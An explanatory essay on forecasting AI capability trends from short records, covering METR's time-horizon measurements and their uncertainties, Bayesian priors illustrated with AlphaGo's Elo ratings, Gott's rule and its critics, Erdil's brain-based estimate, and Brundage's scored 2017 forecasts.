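METR has made about 15% of the tasks in the set public. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 10% for most models, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, which lies between the forecasts from the two slower trends.

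Almost all of that drop came from the five tasks that METR takes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR notes that Opus 4.6 is especially good at this kind of optimisation work and thinks the high scores are legitimate. If so, leaving the tasks out would understate the model's ability, but whether Opus 4.6 appears to confirm an acceleration still depends on a handful of tasks.

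The shape of METR's curve also affects the horizon estimates. Under the formula, failure on very short tasks is extremely unlikely, but models do occasionally fail them, and fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower. METR tested this by replacing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

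METR also tried other methods. Some gave all models the same slope, some allowed a small chance of failure on the easiest tasks, and others used no fixed curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, built his own model and also found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models.

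To compare the methods, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results on those tasks from the results on the others. The version with one slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. Several other methods did about as well as the standard one. METR can therefore use its data to rule out some curves, but several remain that give different estimates for the strongest models.

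The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by professionals come within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where nobody has completed a task, 80% of researchers' estimates come within a factor of four. This uncertainty affects the longest tasks most, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more.

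Estimates of task length are noisy, and the longest ones are more likely to be too high than too low, so the longest horizons are probably exaggerated. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10% to 15%. A more elaborate method suggested a reduction of around 30% for the strongest models, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

These adjustments overlap, so subtracting them one after another would be wrong. METR found that reasonable choices mostly gave estimates within its published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in both directions. It considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the method of analysis. Errors that affect all models equally would leave the doubling time unchanged, but several of the problems METR found affect new models more than old ones, which could distort the trend.

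### Where METR's tasks run out

None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR called the set "nearly saturated" because few tasks were left that the best models could not do. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

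The top of the Mythos interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings. That is eight months of progress at 89 days per doubling, or almost a year and a half at 196 days. The three trends predict horizons of about 8, 10 and 14 hours for four months after Opus 4.5, which is roughly when METR tested Mythos. The interval easily includes the two higher predictions, and the lowest is only just outside it. The newest measurement therefore does little to show which trend is right.

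In June METR published three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. A trend line needs a single value for each model, so anyone including Sol has to choose one. By early September METR had added no further models to its chart. METR says its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it cannot test every release. For example, it had no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Missing models matter more in a short series, where each one could noticeably change the slope.

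Metavert projects that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks by mid-2027. If a month is 167 working hours and the forecast starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026, the horizon has to double 3.8 times. That takes until January 2027 at 89 days per doubling, June 2027 at 131 days and February 2028 at 196 days. METR will need much longer tasks to check any of these dates, and changing the tasks has already altered the trend once.

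### Critics and METR's replies

*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* accepts that the data show a trend over several years, but argues that the intervals are too wide to show a trend over shorter periods. Its main example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4. The writer considers Sonnet obviously more capable, but the two models' intervals overlap substantially.

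The criticism is fair when someone infers a change in the trend from one new release. But overlapping intervals make two models seem harder to compare than they are. Both models attempt the same tasks, so if those tasks are unusually easy, both horizons will be overestimated. Comparing the models task by task removes much of this shared error. METR makes a similar point about its doubling times, whose intervals allow for an entirely new selection of tasks even though its old and new task sets mostly overlap.

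METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) also warns that many people overstate the precision of METR's measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. It was written by one of the original paper's main authors, who still believes in the core results.

Other critics ask why METR fits an exponential curve. METR answers that it compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. The comparison is good evidence against linear growth over the six years it covered, but weaker evidence about the present, because it ended before most of the models behind the faster trend came out.

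METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small differences in early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Both reasons are sound, but they do not make continued exponential growth more likely. Sandberg and colleagues showed with examples that growth can fit an exponential perfectly until shortly before it slows.

Even an exact horizon might not apply to other kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear scoring rules, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. It also found exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. The growth rate may therefore carry over to other kinds of work better than the horizon itself.

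### Cyber tasks and research that Claude leads

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models exceeded both trends, and the institute said it was "too early to tell" whether they marked a new trend.

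Over two years, a doubling time of about 8 months gives 8-fold growth, and one of 4.7 months gives 34-fold. Two models above the 4.7-month line could mean that the doubling time has fallen again, in which case the gap between new models and the line will keep widening. They could also reflect a single jump, after which the doubling time returns to 4.7 months and the gap stays the same. A forecaster needs models from later dates to tell which has happened, because two models that came out close together provide little information about whether the gap is widening.

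Anthropic has published an even shorter series of estimates of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. If it grew by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach 100% in early 2028. If it instead grew by the same factor each month, starting from 1%, it would pass 100% in November 2026, which is impossible for a share. The February figure is only an upper limit, and starting from 0.1% instead of 1% would add more than three doublings to the same six months.

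Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A newer model might rate the same work differently, and Anthropic's staff might hand over more tasks without any change in what Claude can do. The rise from almost nothing to a quarter is large enough to be good evidence that Anthropic's way of working changed. But the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over, so the rise is a poor guide to how quickly Claude will come to lead the rest of the work.

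### A trend that pools many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces dependence on any one test. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, it combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model, so it can still distinguish models that have reached the top of a single test. Four tasks would be very unlikely to change a model's score by 40%, as they did with Opus 4.6's horizon.

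According to Epoch AI's November 2026 update, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. For models without this feature, the rate was 6 points a year.

This supports the view that progress sped up in 2024 and makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks created the acceleration. Points on Epoch's index don't convert to hours of work, though, so its rate of 14 points a year cannot show whether METR's doubling time is 89 days or 131. Epoch's starting date is better than an arbitrary year because it matches a known change in how companies build models, but it means the faster trend covers only about two years.

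Pooling benchmarks makes each model's score more reliable, but it does not increase the number of models. Mostly the same companies, and many of the same releases, set the records on both Epoch's index and METR's chart. If those companies run short of computing power or their methods stop improving, both trends will slow together. The past match between the two trends is therefore weaker evidence that they will continue than a match between two independent series would be.

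## Combining a short record with prior knowledge

A forecaster with two or three observations usually knows other things, such as how fast similar programs have improved or how much a company is spending on the problem. Bayes's rule combines this knowledge, stated as a prior, with the short record. When the record is as short as AlphaGo's, the answer depends mostly on the prior.

### Weighting a single gain

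Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate a program's drift, its average gain per period. The prior is a bell curve centred on the expected rate, with a standard deviation of s. The record contains m changes with a noise of K, so their average has a variance of K²/m, as in Farmer and Lafond's model. Weighting the prior and the data in inverse proportion to their variances gives:

estimate = prior rate + w × (observed rate − prior rate)

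w = s² / (s² + K²/m)

Here w is the weight on the data, which is close to 1 if the forecaster had little idea of the rate beforehand, or if the record is long and steady. The prior has the same weight as K²/s² observed changes.

For AlphaGo, the older trend of about 200 Elo points a year gives a prior rate of 83 points per five months. The only observed change, from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee, was 595 points, so m is 1. If K is assumed to be 300 and s is 100, the weight on the data is 10,000 / (10,000 + 90,000), or 0.1, and the estimate is 83 + 0.1 × (595 − 83), or about 134 points. If s is 300, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 339 points.

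The table projects several such estimates forward from AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739.

| Prior spread (s) | Weight on the data | Estimated gain per five months | Forecast for the turn of 2017 | Forecast for October 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (old trend only) | 0 | 83 | 3,900 | 4,060 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 134 | 3,990 | 4,250 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 339 | 4,380 | 5,030 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 553 | 4,790 | 5,840 |
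| No prior (data only) | 1 | 595 | 4,870 | 6,000 |
| DeepMind's later rating | – | – | 4,858 | 5,185 |

These forecasters all saw the same two ratings, yet their forecasts for October 2017 differ by almost 2,000 points. The later ratings don't show whose prior was best, because ignoring the prior gave the best forecast for the turn of 2017 and an s of 300 gave the best forecast for October. The 595-point gain was also little help in choosing between priors, since it was only about 1.3 times as likely with an s of 300 as with an s of 100.

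A forecaster with an s of 100 would need nine observed changes, or almost four years of results, before the data counted for as much as the prior. Such a forecaster would be slow to recognize rapid improvement, but would also be less misled by a bad measurement. For example, AlphaGo Lee's rating on DeepMind's spring 2016 chart was about 760 points above the later figure. That error would have raised the estimated gain by 76 points with an s of 100, by 380 with an s of 300, and by the full 760 with no prior.

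### Allowing for a new regime

With a single bell curve as the prior, w doesn't depend on how surprising the result is. If s is 100, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the observation, whether the program gained 200 points or 1,000. But a very large gain may mean that the situation has changed, for instance because a rich company has started working on the problem.

A mixture prior allows for this. Suppose the forecaster gives a 90% probability to the ordinary regime, with a rate of 83 and an s of 100, and 10% to a new regime, with a rate of 500 and an s of 300. The noise is 300 in both. After each observation, the forecaster updates the regimes' probabilities based on how likely the observation was under each, updates the rate within each regime, and averages the two rates, weighted by the new probabilities.

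| Observed gain | Estimate with the ordinary prior alone | Probability of the new regime | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95 | 6% | 111 |
| 595 | 134 | 23% | 230 |
| 1,000 | 175 | 73% | 597 |

A gain of 595 is about 2.7 times as likely under the new regime, which raises that regime's probability from 10% to 23%. A gain of 1,000 is 25 times as likely, so the forecaster largely abandons the old trend. The average rate can be misleading, though. After the 595-point gain, the two regimes have rates of about 134 and 548. Their probability-weighted average is about 230, but few programs in either regime would improve at that rate. Reporting both rates with their probabilities is more useful.

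The mixture still depends on judgement. Someone who had started with a 30% probability of a new regime would have reached 54% and an estimate of about 356. That might have been a reasonable starting point by February 2016, when it was public knowledge that DeepMind had joined the field. A forecaster also has to choose the new regime's rate before seeing the result, and it is easier to choose 500 after learning AlphaGo's gain.

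### Predicting a total from one number

People often make similar judgements without calculating anything. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested how good these judgements are. They asked two groups of undergraduates, of 208 and 142, to predict totals such as a man's life span from his present age, or a film's total earnings from its earnings so far. The two groups covered nine kinds of total, and each student saw one of five possible values for each total they predicted.

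The researchers compared the median answers with a Bayesian calculation. If T is the unknown total and t is the value seen so far, then:

probability of T given t ∝ prior probability of T × 1/T, for T ≥ t

The factor 1/T comes from assuming that t is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and T. The researchers took the priors from real data, such as the earnings of 5,302 films, and used the median of the resulting distribution as the best prediction.

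The shape of the prior determines what kind of prediction is best. Life spans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, so about 75 is a sensible prediction for a man of 18, 39 or 51. Film earnings follow a power law, in which a few films earn far more than the rest. The best prediction is about one and a half times the earnings so far, so a film that has made $40 million should reach about $60 million. The reigns of pharaohs follow an Erlang distribution, which has a thinner tail, and the best prediction adds a fixed number of years to the time the pharaoh has already ruled.

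The median answers were close to the calculated ones for life spans, film earnings, film running times, poem lengths and the terms of members of Congress. They were also close for cake baking times, which have an irregular distribution. The researchers dropped a question about marriages because 52% of the students said marriages last forever. They had no agreed distribution for phone waiting times.

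For pharaohs, the answers had the right pattern but were too high. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a typical reign lasted, the median answer was 30 years. With a prior that has that median, the prediction is about 12 more years, however long the pharaoh has already ruled. With the true prior, it is 6.5. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students reasoned from modern monarchs and did not adjust enough for shorter lives in ancient Egypt. A forecaster who borrows a rate of progress from another technology can make the same mistake by choosing the right kind of curve but the wrong average.

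The medians could have matched the calculation this closely even if no individual student knew the distributions. In 2008 Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed that a much simpler model could produce the same medians. In their model, each person remembers only about two cases, such as the ages at which two relatives died, and answers with the smaller. If the value in the question is larger than both, the person adds a percentage to it.

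*The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) tested this by asking the same people repeatedly, with each new value drawn at random from between zero and the person's previous answer. In theory, if people use Bayes's rule, their answers will gradually come to follow their prior, whatever the first value was. The results fitted the Bayesian account and contradicted the model in which people rely on a few remembered cases. Griffiths worked on both studies, but the second was a real test because the two models predicted clearly different behaviour.

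Marcus and Davis (2013) criticised the assumptions behind the original calculation, including that an observation is equally likely to come from any point in the total. One question gave the line number of a friend's favourite line of poetry and asked how long the poem was, but favourite lines are usually the first or last. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* had made $158 million of its eventual $533 million after three days, so nobody would have heard that it had made $10 million. Marcus and Davis also noted that plotting predicted totals makes the model look better, since anyone can predict that a 36-year-old will live to at least 36. When they plotted the predicted number of remaining lines instead, people's answers for poems matched the model visibly less well. Griffiths et al. (2012) had already agreed with other critics that claiming behaviour is optimal requires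 strong constraints on the model.

The criticism weakens the claim that people predict optimally, but different priors should still lead to different predictions from the same number. Marcus and Davis's point about sampling also applies to AI. DeepMind announced AlphaGo after it had beaten a professional, so a forecaster who treated the Fan Hui match as a random moment in its development would have been using the wrong likelihood.

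### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how much longer something will last using only its current age. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half of the Wall's existence. The Wall would then stand for between two years and eight months, if three-quarters of its existence had passed, and 24 years, if only a quarter had. It came down 20 years after his visit, within his range.

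Gott usually gives a 95% range, which runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age. The general rule is:

probability that the remaining time is at least Y times the present age = 1 / (1 + Y)

Gott's rule can be used to estimate how much longer an AI trend will continue. METR's series of time horizons starts in 2019, so by 2026 its exponential trend was about seven years old. The rule's 50% range for the remaining time is 2.3 to 21 years, and its 95% range is about nine weeks to 273 years. If the trend instead began with the apparent acceleration of 2024, it was two years old, and the 50% range is eight months to six years.

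*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) gives examples in which Gott's rule is plainly wrong. The rule gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. A prisoner knows that a 30-minute timer will release poison gas and sees that it has been running for 20 minutes. The rule gives a two-thirds chance that at least ten minutes remain, when exactly ten do.

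Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains the error. If we look at random at things in progress, without knowing their ages, half of them will have more time ahead than behind, and Gott's formula holds for every other value of Y too. This is true whatever the durations are, so it tells us nothing about any of them. Once we learn the age, we should rule out all shorter durations and rescale the prior for the longer ones:

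probability of lasting (1 + Y) × t, given an age of t = prior chance of lasting (1 + Y) × t / prior chance of lasting t

This equals Gott's 1 / (1 + Y) only if doubling a duration always halves the prior chance of reaching it. Such a prior favours no particular length of time, and Caves concludes that we should use Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. Human lives, timers and AI trends all have one. For example, forecasters could learn more about how long OpenAI's 2018 compute trend could last from the rising cost of training runs than from the trend's age.

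Caves also rejects the factor 1/T in this kind of calculation, because people are more likely to come across something in progress if it lasts a long time, and this cancels the factor. This affects one of Griffiths and Tenenbaum's questions, in which a reader opens a book at a certain date and sees that a pharaoh has ruled for 11 years. The true prior gives 6.5 more years with the factor and about ten without it. The calculation therefore depends on how the forecaster came to make the observation as well as on the prior.

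### Reference classes, compute tests and private results

A reference class can supply a prior, but cases that seem similar can give very different rates. Before the Seoul match, a forecaster might have compared AlphaGo with earlier Go programs, with Deep Blue, or with neural networks for recognising images. The Go programs provided plenty of data, but mostly from small teams, and Deep Blue was only one case.

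The mixture prior also needs a base rate for new regimes. AI Impacts found large, robust discontinuities in 1.4% of its data points. Using 1.4% instead of 10% as the probability of a new regime lowers the estimated gain after the Fan Hui and Lee matches from 230 to about 150. But this base rate covers every kind of inventor, so it is probably too low when a rich company has just entered the field. Several reference classes may be most useful for checking how much the forecast depends on the choice of class.

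Testing one system at several levels of computing power can show what part of a gain came from hardware. In DeepMind's largest tests of the October program, each doubling of graphics processors added about 40 Elo points. At that rate, AlphaGo would have needed some 30,000 times as much computing power during games to gain 595 points by March. More hardware during games is therefore very unlikely to explain most of the gain. Extra computing power for training could still explain some of it, because tests of a finished program don't measure the effect of training.

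Unpublished results can make the public record out of date. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, notes that AlphaGo Zero already existed when AlphaGo Master played Ke Jie in May 2017, five months before DeepMind announced Zero. If the finished version existed by then, its rating of 5,185 was at most about 255 points below the line through AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, which had reached about 5,440 by late May. Using the announcement date instead gives a gap of 815 points. The earlier date also changes which prior looks best. For late May, an s of 1,000 gives a forecast of about 5,320, which is closer to Zero's rating than the 4,710 given by an s of 300.

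Outsiders can sometimes infer a developer's private test results from its actions. Suppose a forecaster thinks DeepMind would be 80% likely to offer a public match with a million-dollar prize if its tests pointed to a win, and 30% likely if they didn't. If the forecaster had put the chance that the tests pointed to a win at 50%, the announcement should raise it to about 73%. These percentages are guesses, but ignoring the announcement assumes that DeepMind was equally likely to make it either way.

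### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

All of these methods start from a measured rate, which may not exist for a task that no AI system can do. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is a poor guide to such tasks, because forecasters who start from current abilities tend to expect better versions of the same systems and miss new abilities. He accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level.

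Erdil gives several examples. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks that programmers could specify in advance, but deep learning went on to succeed at many tasks that nobody could specify. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, included neither programming nor answering questions. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil retraces this estimate by multiplying the 20% of work exposed to language models by the 23% of that work worth automating, then by the resulting gain in productivity. He considers the estimate reasonable for improved language models but thinks it leaves out all the new abilities that future systems will have.

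For these tasks, Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves they are possible. He estimates that a system needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second to run, 10²⁴ operations to train, as much data as a person sees while growing up, and a good enough learning algorithm. Companies already have everything except the algorithm. Evolution produced one, and Erdil takes 10⁴⁵ operations as an upper limit on the computation that required. He assumes that AI developers have spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations so far, and that the amount they still need is equally likely to fall in any power-of-ten range up to the limit.

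If they have used 10³⁰, 15 powers of ten are left. He expects total computing to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of them, so the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores support Erdil's criticism of extrapolating from near zero, since a line through the spring 2026 results would have completely missed the summer's rise. His case for reasoning from the brain instead is weaker. He chose examples in which people who extrapolated were wrong, and his best-known example of reasoning from the brain, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, is not yet due. Forecasters can also extrapolate from a broader measure than a list of current tasks, such as an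 index that pools many benchmarks.

Erdil's 20% also depends heavily on the prior. If the upper limit were 10³⁵ operations, the same calculation would give 60%, and starting from 10²⁶ with the original limit would give 16%. Like Gott's approach, spreading probability evenly over powers of ten favours no particular scale within the range. Erdil's estimate is most useful as a reason not to treat the absence of a trend as evidence that success is decades away. Once systems begin to succeed at a task, a forecaster can use an estimate like his as the prior and update it with the results.

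### Which level of the trend matters

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a different problem on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* accepts that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But people usually want to know what AI will be able to do when the line reaches a certain height. For example, perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, often improves steadily, but nobody could have used it to predict how well a future model would play chess. People had to train the model and test it to find out. The same is true of the level at which AI becomes able to kill everyone, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that extending the line doesn't help.

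The problem is much smaller when the scale includes the level of interest. Go forecasters knew roughly what Elo rating a program needed to beat Lee Sedol, because Lee had a rating on a similar scale. METR's time horizons can also be understood in terms of human work, although a system that can complete month-long software tasks might still fail at other month-long jobs. For measures such as perplexity, researchers can test several models on both the measure and the ability of interest and estimate the relationship, but only if some models have already reached that ability. No such data exist for a level of ability that no system has reached, so the argument is hard to answer in that case.

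A trend can still narrow the range of dates when the level is uncertain. Suppose an ability appears at a METR time horizon somewhere between one working month (167 hours) and one working year (about 2,000 hours). The longer horizon is 12 times the shorter, or about 3.6 doublings, which would take roughly 10, 15 or 23 months at METR's three doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days. That range is useful for forecasting the date if growth continues and the ability depends on the time horizon. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the second condition, and they add that better algorithms could make the graph irrelevant.

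### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

Brundage tested some of these methods by publishing AI forecasts with probabilities in January 2017 and scoring them a year later. The most quantitative forecasts concerned Atari video games, a common test for learning programs. On the scale he used, 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a professional game tester. In 2016 he had drawn a straight line and an exponential curve through past results. He predicted that the best median score across the games would end that year roughly between the two, at 190% to 250%. This was about right, so he used much the same method for 2017.

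| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
| Superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, a hard Atari game | 70% | False | 0.49 |
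| Superhuman play in Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Impressive progress in applying skills learned on one task to others | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| AlphaGo not beaten by a human | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| A top-three StarCraft program that uses deep learning | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| Atari learning from 5% of the data an earlier program needed | 70% | True | 0.09 |

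Brundage calculated a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% every time. His formula seems to include a twelfth forecast that he meant to exclude because it depended on another forecast being true. Without the twelfth forecast, the score is 0.21.

That score is better than it sounds, because most of his probabilities were between 60% and 80%. Even if they had all been exactly right, he could have expected a score of about 0.19. He could also have expected 7.75 of the 11 forecasts to come true, and seven did. This suggests that his probabilities were fairly realistic, but 11 forecasts are too few to establish it, and some were closely related. For example, the second Atari forecast could not come true without the first.

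The three forecasts based on Atari trends had an average score of 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the other eight. Brundage concluded that he had done best where he could extend a quantitative trend. He had trusted a few optimistic experts on speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge, and taken excitement about applying skills across tasks as a sign of coming success. All four failed forecasts overestimated progress, but several of his forecasts had no upper limit, so they could not have failed by underestimating it.

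The success of the Atari forecasts may have depended on increased computing power. The best median score, 434%, came from Ape-X, which used far more computing power than earlier programs. The best score Brundage knew of from a program with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari programs who helped him judge the results, thought all three trend forecasts would have failed if computing power had been held equal. The three forecasts would then have averaged 0.45, and Brundage's overall score would have been 0.30, worse than if he had answered 50% every time.

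The trends therefore predicted what researchers would achieve with whatever resources they chose to use, but not how much their algorithms would improve. Brundage had written in his original forecasts that he could use Farmer and Lafond's error bars to improve on simple extrapolation. He had also suggested comparing AI progress with the growth in researchers, data and hardware behind it.
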